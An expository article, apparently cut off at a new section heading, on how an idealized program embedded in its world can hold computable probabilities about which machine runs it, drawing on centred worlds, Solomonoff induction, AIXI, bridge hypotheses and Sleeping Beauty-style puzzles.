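# Computable Beliefs About One's Own Location: Agents That Are Programs Inside the World They Reason About

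## Why a program needs beliefs about the machine running it

A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is. Such beliefs interest philosophers because a person can know every fact about how the world is and still lack them. Mathematicians and computer scientists who study idealized intelligent agents have run into the same gap. An agent that is a program runs on a machine in the world it reasons about, and a complete description of that world may leave open which machine is running the agent. This raises the questions of what probabilities the agent should assign to the candidate machines and whether any program could compute them. The subject draws on epistemology, the theory of computation and the mathematical theory of learning, and many of its results concern agents with unlimited time and memory.

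### One program on two machines

Suppose an engineer installs the same program on two machines, one in a cellar and one in an attic. Both copies start in the same state and always receive the same inputs, which include a full description of the world, down to the wiring of each machine. Each copy can answer any question about either machine from this description, but it cannot determine which machine it is running on.

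Suppose the same program runs on two machines, one in the cellar and one in the attic, and receives the same inputs on both. It passes through the same states on each, so if it names one machine as its location, it prints the same answer in both places, and one of the printouts is false. More study of those inputs will not help, so the program can do no better than divide its confidence between the two machines.

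Copies of this kind need no special engineering. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a world sufficiently larger than an agent might well contain other copies of it. They imagine two robots with the same source code and the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as though its decision controlled both. Their question is about choice, but the puzzle about belief arises even for a program that has nothing to decide.

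### Embedded agents, locations and located hypotheses

The program in the cellar is an embedded agent, which means that it is part of the world it reasons about and that this world computes it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes this idea by treating the environment as a computation that can simulate any algorithm and whose state changes carry out each step of the agent's program. Demski and Garrabrant contrast embedded agents with "dualistic" ones, which resemble a person playing a video game. The player sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about his own brain. An embedded agent has no such clearly defined inputs and outputs. It is smaller than its world and made of the same material, so the world could contain a second copy of it.

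An agent's location is the machine that runs it and, when timing matters, the step at which the machine runs it. Timing matters, for example, if a machine saves the program's state, runs for another hour, then restores the saved state and feeds in the same inputs again. The program goes through the same computation twice and cannot tell the first run from the second.

Philosophers have made the same point about people. Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977) describes an amnesiac, Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library. He reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but however much he reads, he does not know who or where he is until he is ready to say "I am Rudolf Lingens" and "this place is aisle five, floor six". David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) goes further, describing two gods who know every proposition that is true of their world.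 One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which god he is. If such ignorance is possible, they must lack something other than a proposition about the world, because they already know every true one.

Lewis concluded that the objects of belief are sets of what philosophers now call centred worlds, which draw finer distinctions than sets of possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) suggests thinking of a centred world as a triple of a world, a time and an individual. Perry instead kept ordinary propositions as the things people believe and put the difference into the mental state by which they believe them, so Lingens, on recovering, may enter a new state without learning a new proposition. Lewis's version is more useful for a theory of probability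 because it supplies a set of alternatives among which an agent can divide its confidence.

The complaint that these cases are far-fetched applies much less to programs than to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes part of the complaint by noting that ordinary people nearly always have some description that they take to fit them alone. If Lingens thinks of himself as the only bearded man in a plaid shirt reading that biography, then a plain fact about where that man is standing will tell him where he is. To prevent this, the example needs a second bearded reader, and each such repair makes the story stranger. With a program, an engineer can create the problem just by installing the software twice, because any description that the cellar copy can assemble from its inputs fits the attic copy equally well.

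A located hypothesis is a pair (*w*, *m*) of a possible world *w* and a location *m* in it, which makes it a centred world under another name. A world with three machines that might be running the agent yields three located hypotheses. If P gives the agent's probabilities, then the probability of a world is the sum over its locations:

P(*w*) = Σ P(*w*, *m*), summed over the locations *m* in *w*.

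In the two-machine case, the agent is certain of the world, so P(*w*) = 1 and P(*w*, cellar) + P(*w*, attic) = 1. No fact about *w* determines how the probability is divided between the two locations, but new evidence can change the division. If a camera on one machine turns on and shows a skylight, the two copies no longer receive identical inputs, and the copy that sees the skylight can rule out the cellar.

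### How location changes the right action

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015), a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a game in which an agent's best action depends on the machine running it. In this Heating Up game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes, designed to give each agent only one. The agent can take a single prize (action P) or try to crack the box open and take all ten (action X), which requires reversing a hash, a very large computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys itself if the agent gives off too much heat, in which case the agent gets nothing whichever action it chooses. Otherwise, P yields 1 and X yields 10.

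Soares says that whether a clever agent can work out X without ever getting too hot depends on the environment and on "the agent's specific hardware". Suppose the program plays the game on one of the two machines. The cellar machine has a large fan and stays cool through the computation, but the attic machine overheats. The program knows both facts, but it also needs the probability *p* that the machine running it is one that stays cool. Trying for all ten prizes has an expected reward of 10 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 10*p*, and the safe action has a reward of 1, so the agent should make the attempt only when *p* exceeds 0.1.

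With its confidence evenly divided between cellar and attic, the program has *p* = 0.5, values the attempt at 5, and should go ahead. Suppose that the engineer had installed it on twenty machines, only one of them with a fan. An even division now gives *p* = 0.05, the attempt is worth 0.5, and the program should take its single prize. In neither case does it have anything left to learn about the world. (The arithmetic assumes that the agent counts only the reward at its own location, and that weighing up the gamble produces little heat of its own.)

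Soares also uses the Heating Up game to show a limit of the standard mathematical setting, which he takes from Marcus Hutter. In that setting, an agent sends actions out through one channel and receives observations and rewards through another, and the rewards depend on the actions sent. The game does not fit because the heat comes from the computing that leads up to the action. Two agents may both send out X even though one of them melted the box while computing it. Soares argues that scoring an agent in such a game requires first locating it within its environment, and he leaves open how to do that.

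### Three grades of computability

The agent in the game has to compare *p* with 0.1. Whether it can depends on how well a program can approximate *p*, and the theory of computation distinguishes several cases. The definitions below follow *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), except that of a computable distribution, which is standard.

A distribution is computable if a single program can return every probability to any requested precision. For example, suppose there are infinitely many machines, numbered from 1, and machine *n* has probability 2^(−*n*). This distribution is computable because a program can take *n* and print that fraction. Irrational probabilities can also be computable. An agent could give the cellar 1/√2 and the attic the remainder, since a program can print 1/√2 to any number of digits. In the Heating Up game, an agent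 with computable beliefs can safely act on an estimate of *p* that is accurate to within 0.001. It can choose wrongly only if *p* is within 0.001 of the threshold, and then the mistake lowers its expected reward by at most 0.01.

A function *f* is lower semicomputable when some program produces, for each input *x*, a sequence of fractions that never decreases and converges to *f*(*x*). One example is the function that equals 1 if program *x* eventually halts and 0 if it runs forever. A program can approximate this function from below by running *x* and printing 0 at every step until *x* halts, then 1 at every step after that. A 0 after a billion steps does not show whether *x* will run forever or halt within another minute, and Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every *x*, whether *x* halts. If *p* were lower semicomputable, the agent in the game would know for certain that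 *p* exceeds 0.1 once its estimates passed 0.1. If *p* were 0.04, however, the agent would never receive confirmation that the safe prize is the better choice.

A function is limit computable if a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the right value. The guesses may go up and down, whereas for a lower semicomputable function they may only rise. For example, let *g*(*x*) be 1 if program *x* runs forever and 0 if it halts. A program can compute *g* in the limit by guessing 1 and switching to 0 if *x* halts. Every lower semicomputable function is limit computable, but *g* shows that the converse is false. If a program could also approach *g* from below, running it alongside *x* would settle whether *x* halts. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which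 a user can interrupt at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the truth after a long enough run, but the user does not know how long that is.

Leike and Hutter also argue that any ideal model of reasoning must be at least limit computable, because an ideal that no ordinary machine can approximate is useless. This is a weak requirement. An agent can meet it even if its estimate of *p* is 0.3 today and 0.02 tomorrow, as long as its estimates eventually converge.

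### The universal prior, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

The best-known theory of ideal learning is not computable. Ray Solomonoff considered an agent that receives a sequence of bits, one at a time, and has to predict the next. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could be producing the sequence. Before it sees any data, it gives each program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, a weighting called the universal prior. A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program, which gives a precise form to the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

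In Solomonoff induction, the agent learns from its data by elimination. After each bit, it discards every program that would have printed something else, and it predicts the next bit using the weights of the programs that remain. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent has seen 0101 and only two programs remain. One is 10 bits long and repeats 01 forever, and the other is 14 bits long and prints 0101 and then only 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight of the longer one, so the agent gives probability 16/17 to the next bit being 0.

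In general, the probability that Solomonoff's method gives to an opening stretch of data *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−length of *q*), summed over the programs *q* whose output begins with *x*.

M(*x*) is also the probability that a universal computer, one that can imitate every other computer, would begin by printing *x* if its program were a series of coin flips. Because some programs print *x* and then nothing more, M(*x*0) and M(*x*1) may add up to less than M(*x*). Mathematicians therefore call M a semimeasure rather than a measure, for which the two would always add up to exactly M(*x*).

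The great strength of M is that it dominates every prior μ that a program can generate from random bits. This means that for each such μ there is a constant *c* > 0 such that M(*x*) ≥ *c*·μ(*x*) for every outcome *x*. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give the constant as 2 to the minus the length of the code that tells the universal computer to imitate the machine behind μ. Taking logarithms shows that if the data come from μ and that code is 100 bits long, someone who predicts with M will lose at most 100 bits more on the logarithmic score, over the whole future, than someone who knew μ from the start.

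The guarantee depends on realizability, the condition that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. When this holds, the prior contains a "grain of truth", a phrase that Meulemans and colleagues trace to Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's work in game theory.

M is lower semicomputable, because a program can approximate it from below by running all programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that finishes printing *x*. But Leike and Hutter give a short proof that M is not computable. If some program computed M, a second program could use it to write out a sequence of bits, choosing each time a bit to which M gives a conditional probability of at most one half. After *t* bits, M has given the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−*t*). But because a program produces the sequence, dominance implies that its probability under M is always at least some fixed *c* > 0. This is a contradiction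 once 2^(−*t*) < *c*. The proof uses only M's dominance over everything that a program can produce, so it also rules out any other computable prior with that property. An agent therefore has to choose between a prior that it can compute and a prior that dominates every computable one.

Prediction is slightly harder, because it requires the conditional probability of the next bits, M(*xy*)/M(*x*). As the computation proceeds, the estimates of the numerator and denominator both rise, so the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter prove that the ratio is limit computable but not lower semicomputable.

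Sunehag and Hutter derive Solomonoff induction from four demands on an agent's behaviour. One is computability, which means that an agent guessing how a sequence will continue should choose a procedure that computes the guess. The others are consistent preferences, initial indifference between programs of equal length, and no change of plan without a reason in the data. The computability demand applies to each hypothesis in the mixture, so every hypothesis is a program, but no program computes the mixture itself.

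Hutter's AIXI extends the method from prediction to action. Its hypotheses are programs that take in the agent's actions and return observations and rewards, again weighted by length. AIXI uses those weights to find the plan with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, then takes that plan's first action. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that AIXI in its default form is not even limit computable, although Leike and Hutter note that versions only required to choose nearly optimal actions are. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist because it treats itself as acting on its environment from outside, and several of its failures result from that assumption. The hypotheses in AIXI's prior specify how the world responds to actions, but not which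 machine in that world is running AIXI.

### The question in its exact form

An embedded agent needs probabilities over pairs of a world and a location. Any finite table of fractions, such as one half for the cellar and one half for the attic, is computable. Computability becomes difficult when the agent, like Solomonoff's predictor, stays open-minded about which world it is in, because a single program must then assign probabilities to infinitely many pairs.

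Must an embedded agent's probabilities over located hypotheses form a computable distribution? Suppose each located hypothesis *h* is a finite string of symbols, and the agent's prior P assigns each *h* a probability, with the probabilities adding up to 1. P is computable if a single program, given any *h* and any whole number *k*, halts and prints a fraction within 2^(−*k*) of P(*h*). A prior over computable worlds can still be incomputable, as Solomonoff's mixture of programs has already shown. The agent's being a program doesn't immediately imply that P is computable either. The agent computes everything it prints, but the probabilities used in a theory to evaluate its choices might be ones it can only approximate, as Leike and Hutter would allow.

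## Where standard Bayesian models fail an agent inside its world

A prior over located hypotheses has to include the world that runs the agent and identify which machine in that world is running the agent. Solomonoff induction and AIXI do neither. Treating the agent's actions as part of its data helps less than one might hope. The usual rule for learning from evidence also fails when the evidence concerns where or when the agent is.

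### An inductor that rules out its own existence

Soares writes that Solomonoff's method solves the learning problem "by simply being larger than the environment". It weighs every program and assumes that one of them is the real world. No computer can run this method exactly, so suppose an engineer builds a reduced version, limited to programs that are shorter than *l* bits and use at most *t* steps of computation between observations. AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI, has limits of this kind.

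Let *l* be 21 and *t* be 1,000. There are about two million programs shorter than 21 bits, and the inductor has to advance each of them by up to 1,000 steps before it can predict the next bit, for a total of up to two billion steps per turn. The world that runs the inductor must carry out all of those steps, so it uses far more than 1,000 steps per turn. But the inductor excluded every such world at the start, so, as Soares puts it, the inductor "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising *t* does not help, because the inductor's own running time rises with it.

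Even a cleverer inductor that avoided running every candidate could not get the same predictions in well under *t* steps, at least when *l* is large enough for a candidate program to contain the inductor's code. The argument is like the one Leike and Hutter used against computing M. Suppose the inductor finished well within *t* steps. Then another program could feed its own past output to the inductor and print whichever bit the inductor assigned the lower probability. This program would be short and fast enough to be a candidate, which leads to the same contradiction as before. An exact inductor therefore takes up at least practically all of the *t* steps, leaving practically none for computing the rest of the world.

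Bayes's rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, so no evidence can raise a prior of zero. Even if a camera showed the inductor its own circuit board, the inductor would still assign all its probability to worlds that lack the computing power to run it.

The full AIXI has no time limit, but it misses its own world for a different reason. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable, whereas AIXI itself is not. A world that contains a second AIXI agent is therefore not among them, and theorems that assume realizability do not apply to it. (Reflective oracles are one proposed way to close this gap.)

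One reply is that a predictor can do well even if all its hypotheses are false. *Embedded World-Models*, a chapter by Demski and Garrabrant from MIRI, which also published Soares's report, largely accepts this. It suggests treating hypotheses as experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. As with M, the agent's starting weight for an expert limits how far its logarithmic score can fall behind that expert's, even if the true world is not among the hypotheses. A small inductor may therefore predict its inputs about as well as the best crude approximation it can run.

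But good prediction guarantees little else. MIRI notes that without realizability, the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever or be badly calibrated, and its estimates of hidden variables may be poor. The agent's location is one such variable. The cellar and the attic can supply identical data for years, so a bound on prediction errors does not limit the agent's errors about which machine it is running on.

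Soares concludes that an embedded agent must reason about worlds that it cannot compute. The laws and starting state of an enormous world may fit into a short program, so an agent could hold the correct hypothesis but lack the time to run it. Such an agent would face logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already believes. Ordinary Bayesian updating does not account for it, because an agent that cannot work out what a hypothesis predicts does not know how much to change the hypothesis's probability when the data arrive. Soares wrote in 2015 that no satisfactory theory of such reasoning existed, and MIRI describes the later work on "logical induction" as an early attempt at one.

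### What it takes for a machine to run a program

A program in Solomonoff's mixture prints a stream of bits. Even if the program computes the agent's world correctly, nothing in it marks any part of its computation as the agent. A located hypothesis must also specify which part of the computation runs the agent.

Soares asks what such a claim means. He says it would be strange to judge an algorithm by how well it learns every computable world, since almost none of those worlds contain it. A natural alternative is to judge it only on the worlds that do, but this requires defining what it means for a world to "embed" an algorithm, and he reports that people's intuitions about this "have been difficult to formalize".

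A definition of what counts as running the agent's program can easily be too broad. For a clock that only counts upwards, someone could draw up a table that pairs each number *n* with the state of the program after *n* steps. According to this table, the clock passes through the program's states in the right order. But whoever made the table did all the computation, and another table would make the same clock "run" a different program. A stricter definition could require the pairing to hold also for inputs that the clock could have received but did not. This excludes the simple clock, because its count doesn't depend on its inputs, but a clock that also records its inputs would still meet the definition with a longer table.

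A definition can also be too strict. If it requires a machine to contain the program's exact instructions, the attic machine may fail just because it translates them into a different instruction set or sometimes pauses to do other work. A usable definition would allow translation and pauses without letting the table do the computing. It might also count any machine whose answers always match the program's, but no general procedure can check whether two programs always give the same answers.

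*The World Is Bigger!* starts from an environment that can simulate every algorithm, which guarantees that some state of the environment will run the agent. This is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to measure an agent's capabilities relative to its world. Listing the agent's locations also requires a rule for finding where the agent runs in a particular history of that world. The choice of rule affects the probabilities. If the attic machine does not count as running the program, the two-machine case has only one located hypothesis, and the program can be certain that it is in the cellar.

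### Bridge hypotheses

An agent also has to connect its model of the world to the data it receives. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Rob Bensinger calls a rule that makes this connection a bridge hypothesis. His example is a program named Cai, which receives colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. It has received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY so far, where the letters stand for cyan, yellow and magenta. Cai assumes that its world is a three-by-three grid of white, black and gray tiles that change by fixed local laws, and that Cai itself is the black tile in the middle. It also assumes that the colours in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east.

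Bensinger gives two hypotheses that fit these data. In Hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta, but the laws are rather complicated. Neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile. Hypothesis B has simpler laws, in which neighbouring gray and white tiles swap shades and nothing else ever changes, but it requires a quirk in Cai's senses that makes a gray tile to the north look cyan, as though it were black. The two hypotheses predict different colours for what Cai will see next.

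The choice of prior determines how much complexity in the bridge an agent will accept in exchange for simpler laws. If the prior penalizes complicated bridges too little, Bensinger warns, an agent can justify believing that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience. If it penalizes them too much, the agent will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

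Suppose, for illustration, that A needs 40 bits for its laws and 10 for its bridge, while B needs 30 and 16. A prior that weights hypotheses by total length gives A 50 bits and B 46, making B 16 times as probable as A. A prior that counts each bit of the bridge twice gives A 60 bits and B 62, making A four times as probable as B. Solomonoff's theory doesn't settle which prior to use, because its programs print the agent's data directly and have no separate part for the bridge.

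Bridge hypotheses can also link an agent to its own hardware. Bensinger imagines a program that examines its transistors and finds that each has a positive or a negative voltage. The program must still work out which voltage corresponds to the 1s it handles internally. He adds that a program that could sense how much memory it was using could infer that the universe contains a copy of it with at least that much memory. This would be evidence about its location, since a program using ten gigabytes could rule out the attic if the machine there had only eight.

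Programmers might try to avoid this by writing a fixed bridge into the agent. Bensinger objects that the programmers aren't certain of the true bridge themselves, and that the agent's hardware may change. In the two-machine case, an engineer who writes "this program is running in the cellar" into the code and installs it on both machines gives the attic copy a false belief that no evidence can remove.

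A bridge hypothesis supplies the missing variable by adding to Cai's model the claim that Cai is the middle tile. But that claim cannot be the whole truth, because a tile with three possible shades is far too simple to carry out Cai's reasoning. As Bensinger notes, either Cai's computations take place outside the grid or the world is much more complicated than Cai thinks. The example shows how to link a model to data, but not how the model could contain the computation that uses it.

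MIRI presents a similar scheme, in which an agent keeps separate accounts of what it knows by introspection, what the universe is like, and how the two connect. MIRI also acknowledges that babies do not seem to learn this way, and that the philosopher Thomas Nagel would object that each hypothesis describes the world from outside, as a "view from nowhere". The point about babies is a weak objection to an ideal theory, which need not describe how anyone learns. Nagel's objection is more serious for self-locating belief, because the bridge between the first two accounts must supply all the information about where the agent is.

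### An agent made of bits on the world's tape

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring put the agent into the world from the start, in two stages. A "space-embedded" agent keeps its code and memory in the environment, which can read and rewrite them, but a separate device of unlimited power still does the agent's computing. A "space-time-embedded" agent has no such device, and the environment computes what the agent does next. One can picture the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other.

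If π is the content of the agent's tape at the next moment, the value of a history *h* of that tape is

V(*h*) = Σ ρ(π | *h*) · [γ · *u*(*h*π) + V(*h*π)], summed over the possible contents π.

Here ρ(π | *h*) is the probability that the environment turns the agent into π, *u* measures how good the resulting history is, and γ is the weight given to that moment. The formula has no separate term for the agent's choice, because the environment computes whatever the agent does. The best agent is the highest-value starting string within some maximum length.

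Orseau and Ring illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The agent begins as a small square of cells and scores 1 at each step while a pattern called its "heart" survives. Gliders, patterns that travel across the grid, may come from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and the agent may have to learn about its surroundings to survive at all.

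Orseau and Ring note that the boundary between agent and surroundings may blur or vanish once the grid starts to change. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss. They also mention the question of which environments most probably generated a given set of bits that implements an agent. This last question is close to asking what an agent should believe about its location, but they say they do not try to answer it.

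Soares objects that the theory needs ρ to start with, and that ρ must already describe our beliefs about the environment. The theory therefore does little to explain how an embedded agent should form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. MIRI adds that the formula takes the position of a designer outside the world who selects an agent to put into it, a position that no embedded agent can occupy. Wyeth and Hutter object instead that the model captures the problems of embeddedness with so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

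The objections from Soares and MIRI seem decisive on the question of location, though they leave the formula intact as a standard for comparing designs. The formula contains a location, the tape on which the designer writes the first string, but the designer fixes it in advance. If the environment copied that string onto a second tape, the formula would still score the first, and neither copy could use the formula to work out how likely it was to be the one being scored.

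### Treating one's own actions as data

A less drastic idea is to keep AIXI but let it treat its own actions as something the world produces. AIXI's ordinary hypotheses take the actions as given and predict only the percepts, each of which is an observation together with a reward. In Wyeth and Hutter's variant, joint AIXI, each hypothesis predicts the whole history of actions and percepts. The agent then plans by working out how likely each percept is, given the history and the action it is considering. This seems a natural step towards embeddedness, because a world that runs the agent produces both its actions and its percepts.

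The change affects what the agent learns from its own actions. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally probable, and one gives probability 0.9 to the agent's pressing a lever while the other gives it 0.1. Ordinary AIXI learns nothing about its world from pressing the lever, but joint AIXI treats the press as evidence and raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.9. If good things happen under the first hypothesis whether or not the agent presses the lever, joint AIXI has a reason to press it even though pressing it causes nothing. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates as well as by what it causes.

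Does joint AIXI learn its environment? It chooses actions by searching for the best plan. This search is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so the process that generates its history is not among those hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter cannot say much about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks them. They use about the simplest possible environment, in which the agent sends one bit and the environment returns the same bit as a reward.

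Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns this environment whatever the actions are. If its prior gives the copying rule a weight of 1/1,024, the total probability it gives the true percepts never drops below 1/1,024, however long the game lasts. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for joint AIXI, some sequence of actions makes this probability fall to zero, so the joint model does not dominate the ordinary one. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that the ordinary model does not dominate the joint one either.

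The proof depends on a result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*. They asked whether Solomonoff's predictor can learn a pattern in some of the bits of a sequence when the other bits follow no computable rule. In their example, each even bit repeats the odd bit before it, which they say any child would quickly learn. The predictor has trouble because M is missing some probability, which belongs to programs that print a string and then nothing more.

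The missing share, which is M's probability that the sequence ends at a string *z*, can be nearly all of M(*z*). The following procedure builds such a string from a large number *n*. It runs a program that approximates M from below, and whenever the estimate for *z*0 or *z*1 rises above 2^(−*n*), it extends *z* with the other bit. Each extension abandons a branch that holds more than 2^(−*n*) of the probability, so the procedure must stop after fewer than 2^*n* extensions. Both continuations of the final *z* then have probability at most 2^(−*n*). But M(*z*) is at least about 1/*n*², up to a constant factor, because a short program can produce *z* from *n* by following this procedure. For *n* = 50, that is roughly 1/2,500 for *z*, compared with less than one in a thousand billion for its two continuations together.

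Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many pieces of this kind and double every bit, which produces the copying pattern. At infinitely many even positions, M assigns at least some fixed share of its probability to the sequence ending, so its probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1. In Wyeth and Hutter's version, the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards. The product of infinitely many factors that each fall short of 1 by at least a fixed amount is zero.

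The failure is limited. Lattimore and colleagues note that M's probability for the copied bit always stays above some positive constant, and that M can still be used for prediction by picking the likelier bit. They also repair the failure by normalizing M, which means ignoring the possibility that the sequence ends and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If M gives 0.3 to the copied bit, 0.001 to the other bit and 0.699 to the end, the normalized probability of the copied bit is 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. Their theorem covers any rule that a program can apply to every string to decide whether to predict the next bit and, if so, which value to predict. If the rule is right whenever it makes a prediction, the normalized predictor's probability for the bits it predicts converges to 1, whatever the other bits are.

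Wyeth and Hutter apply this to joint AIXI and conclude that the normalized version learns every deterministic environment that is lower semicomputable and never stops, even when an adversary picks the actions. The proof of the original theorem relied on an unpublished lemma known only from private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, report that they could not find a public proof, and they derive bounds by a different method. They show that the predictor's squared errors on such bits have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero. For some patterns, though, the sum of the errors themselves has no fixed limit. This rules out the bound that Lattimore and colleagues had thought possible, where the total error is at most proportional to the complexity of the rule.

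Two gaps remain. First, nobody has proved the positive result for environments that respond at random, rather than predictably, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely to extend to them. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a version for random rules, but only for a predictor equipped with a reflective oracle. Second, the negative result depends on damaging actions, and no one knows whether joint AIXI, which chooses its own actions, would ever choose them. In the copying environment, an agent seeking reward should always send 1. Its history would then be an endless string of 1s, which even the unnormalized predictor learns easily. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem therefore shows that joint AIXI lacks a guarantee, but not whether it would behave badly in practice.

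Even a complete proof would establish little about location. Normalized joint AIXI learns to predict its next percept, and the program in the cellar could do that perfectly without knowing whether it was in the cellar or the attic. The model's hypotheses now generate the agent's actions, but none of them specifies which machine performs those actions.

### Evidence whose truth depends on where and when one is

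Suppose an agent does have a prior over located hypotheses. The standard way to learn is to conditionalize, which means that when the agent learns *E*, it sets its new probability for each claim *A* to its old probability for *A* given *E*. Lewis wrote in 1979 that replacing worlds with centred worlds would change decision theory "very little". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the replacement takes rather more work than that, as Lewis later acknowledged.

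Conditionalization never lowers a probability of 1 or raises a probability of 0. This suits a claim whose truth doesn't change over time, such as "the atomic number of lead is 82". But the Encyclopedia describes a professor who, at about half past eleven, is certain that it is not yet noon. He should lose that certainty as time passes, but conditionalization keeps his probability at 1. A program that is certain that "fewer than a thousand steps have passed since I started" has the same problem. Richard Jeffrey's more flexible rule, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails in the same way.

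The Encyclopedia sorts the proposed repairs into three groups. Recentering rules translate a belief as the agent moves, so Wednesday's confidence that it is raining today becomes Thursday's confidence that it rained yesterday. Decentering rules first update beliefs about the world, such as whether it rains on Wednesday, and then derive beliefs about location from them. Restriction rules carry forward only the claims whose truth value the agent is certain has not changed. According to the Encyclopedia, philosophers broadly agree that conditionalization needs an amendment of this kind, but they disagree about which one.

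Much of this work responds to the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga introduced to the philosophical literature in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

The engineer can set up the same problem with machines. He tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he runs the program only in the cellar, and if tails, in both the cellar and the attic. Every machine that runs the program gets the same inputs, which describe this arrangement but not the result of the toss. What probability should the program assign to heads?

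The argument for 1/2 begins with the coin. Before the toss, heads has probability 1/2. The program's only evidence is that some machine is running it with these inputs, and this was certain to happen however the coin landed. Bayes's rule gives

P(heads | evidence) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/2.

If the coin landed tails, the inputs don't favour either machine, so the program divides the other half of its probability equally between the two. It assigns 1/2 to heads and the cellar, 1/4 to tails and the cellar, and 1/4 to tails and the attic.

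The argument for 1/3 also assumes that, given tails, the cellar and the attic are equally probable. If the program learned that it was in the cellar, it should consider heads and tails equally probable, because the engineer runs the cellar machine whichever way the coin lands. So before the program learns this, heads-and-cellar must be as probable as tails-and-cellar. All three located hypotheses are therefore equally probable, and each gets 1/3. Frequencies seem to support this. In a thousand tosses, the engineer will start about 500 runs after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of all runs follow heads.

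We can present both answers as ways of updating a single prior. The prior assigns probability 1/4 to each combination of a coin result and a machine, including heads and the attic machine, even though that machine stays idle after heads. The program then learns that it is not on an idle machine.

| Located hypothesis | Prior | Update worlds, then divide among locations | Update all pairs together |
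|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, cellar | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Heads, attic (idle) | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, cellar | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails, attic | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Total for heads | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The difference comes from what counts as evidence. "Some machine is running this program" is true in both worlds, so it rules out neither. If the coin landed heads, "This machine is running this program" is true in the cellar but false in the attic, so it eliminates one of the four pairs. Someone who prefers 1/2 can object that the prior treats the program as if it might have been an idle machine. It is hard to say what that could mean for something that exists only when a machine runs it.

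Both answers, 1/2 and 1/3, have awkward consequences. Suppose the engineer always runs the cellar machine first, then tosses the coin to decide whether to run the attic machine. If a program that started with 1/2 learns that it is in the cellar and conditionalizes, its probability for heads rises to (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, although nobody has tossed the coin yet. A decentering rule can avoid this, because both worlds contain a copy in the cellar and the news rules out neither, but it means giving up conditionalization for news about location. If tails meant a million more machines, the reasoning behind 1/3 would give heads a probability of one in 1,000,001, and the program would be almost certain that a fair coin had landed tails just because it was running.

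The choice can change what an agent should do. In the Heating Up game, the agent should try for all ten prizes only if the probability *p* that its machine stays cool exceeds 0.1. Suppose that heads means the program runs only in the cellar, where there is a fan, and tails means it runs there and on nineteen machines without fans. A program that assigns probability 1/2 to heads has *p* = 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/20 = 0.525, so it should try for all ten. A program that weighs all 21 located hypotheses equally has *p* = 2/21, or about 0.095, so it should take its single prize. A program can print either fraction exactly, so requiring beliefs to be computable would not settle which value the agent should use.

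## What can be computed about one's own location

Suppose we have defined what it means for a machine to run a program, and have a test that always finishes and determines whether a given machine is running the agent at a given step. A program can then find out, for example, whether machine 7 is running the agent at step 1,000. The agent's probabilities are harder to compute because each one can depend on the answers to infinitely many such questions.

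### Machines that may never start the agent

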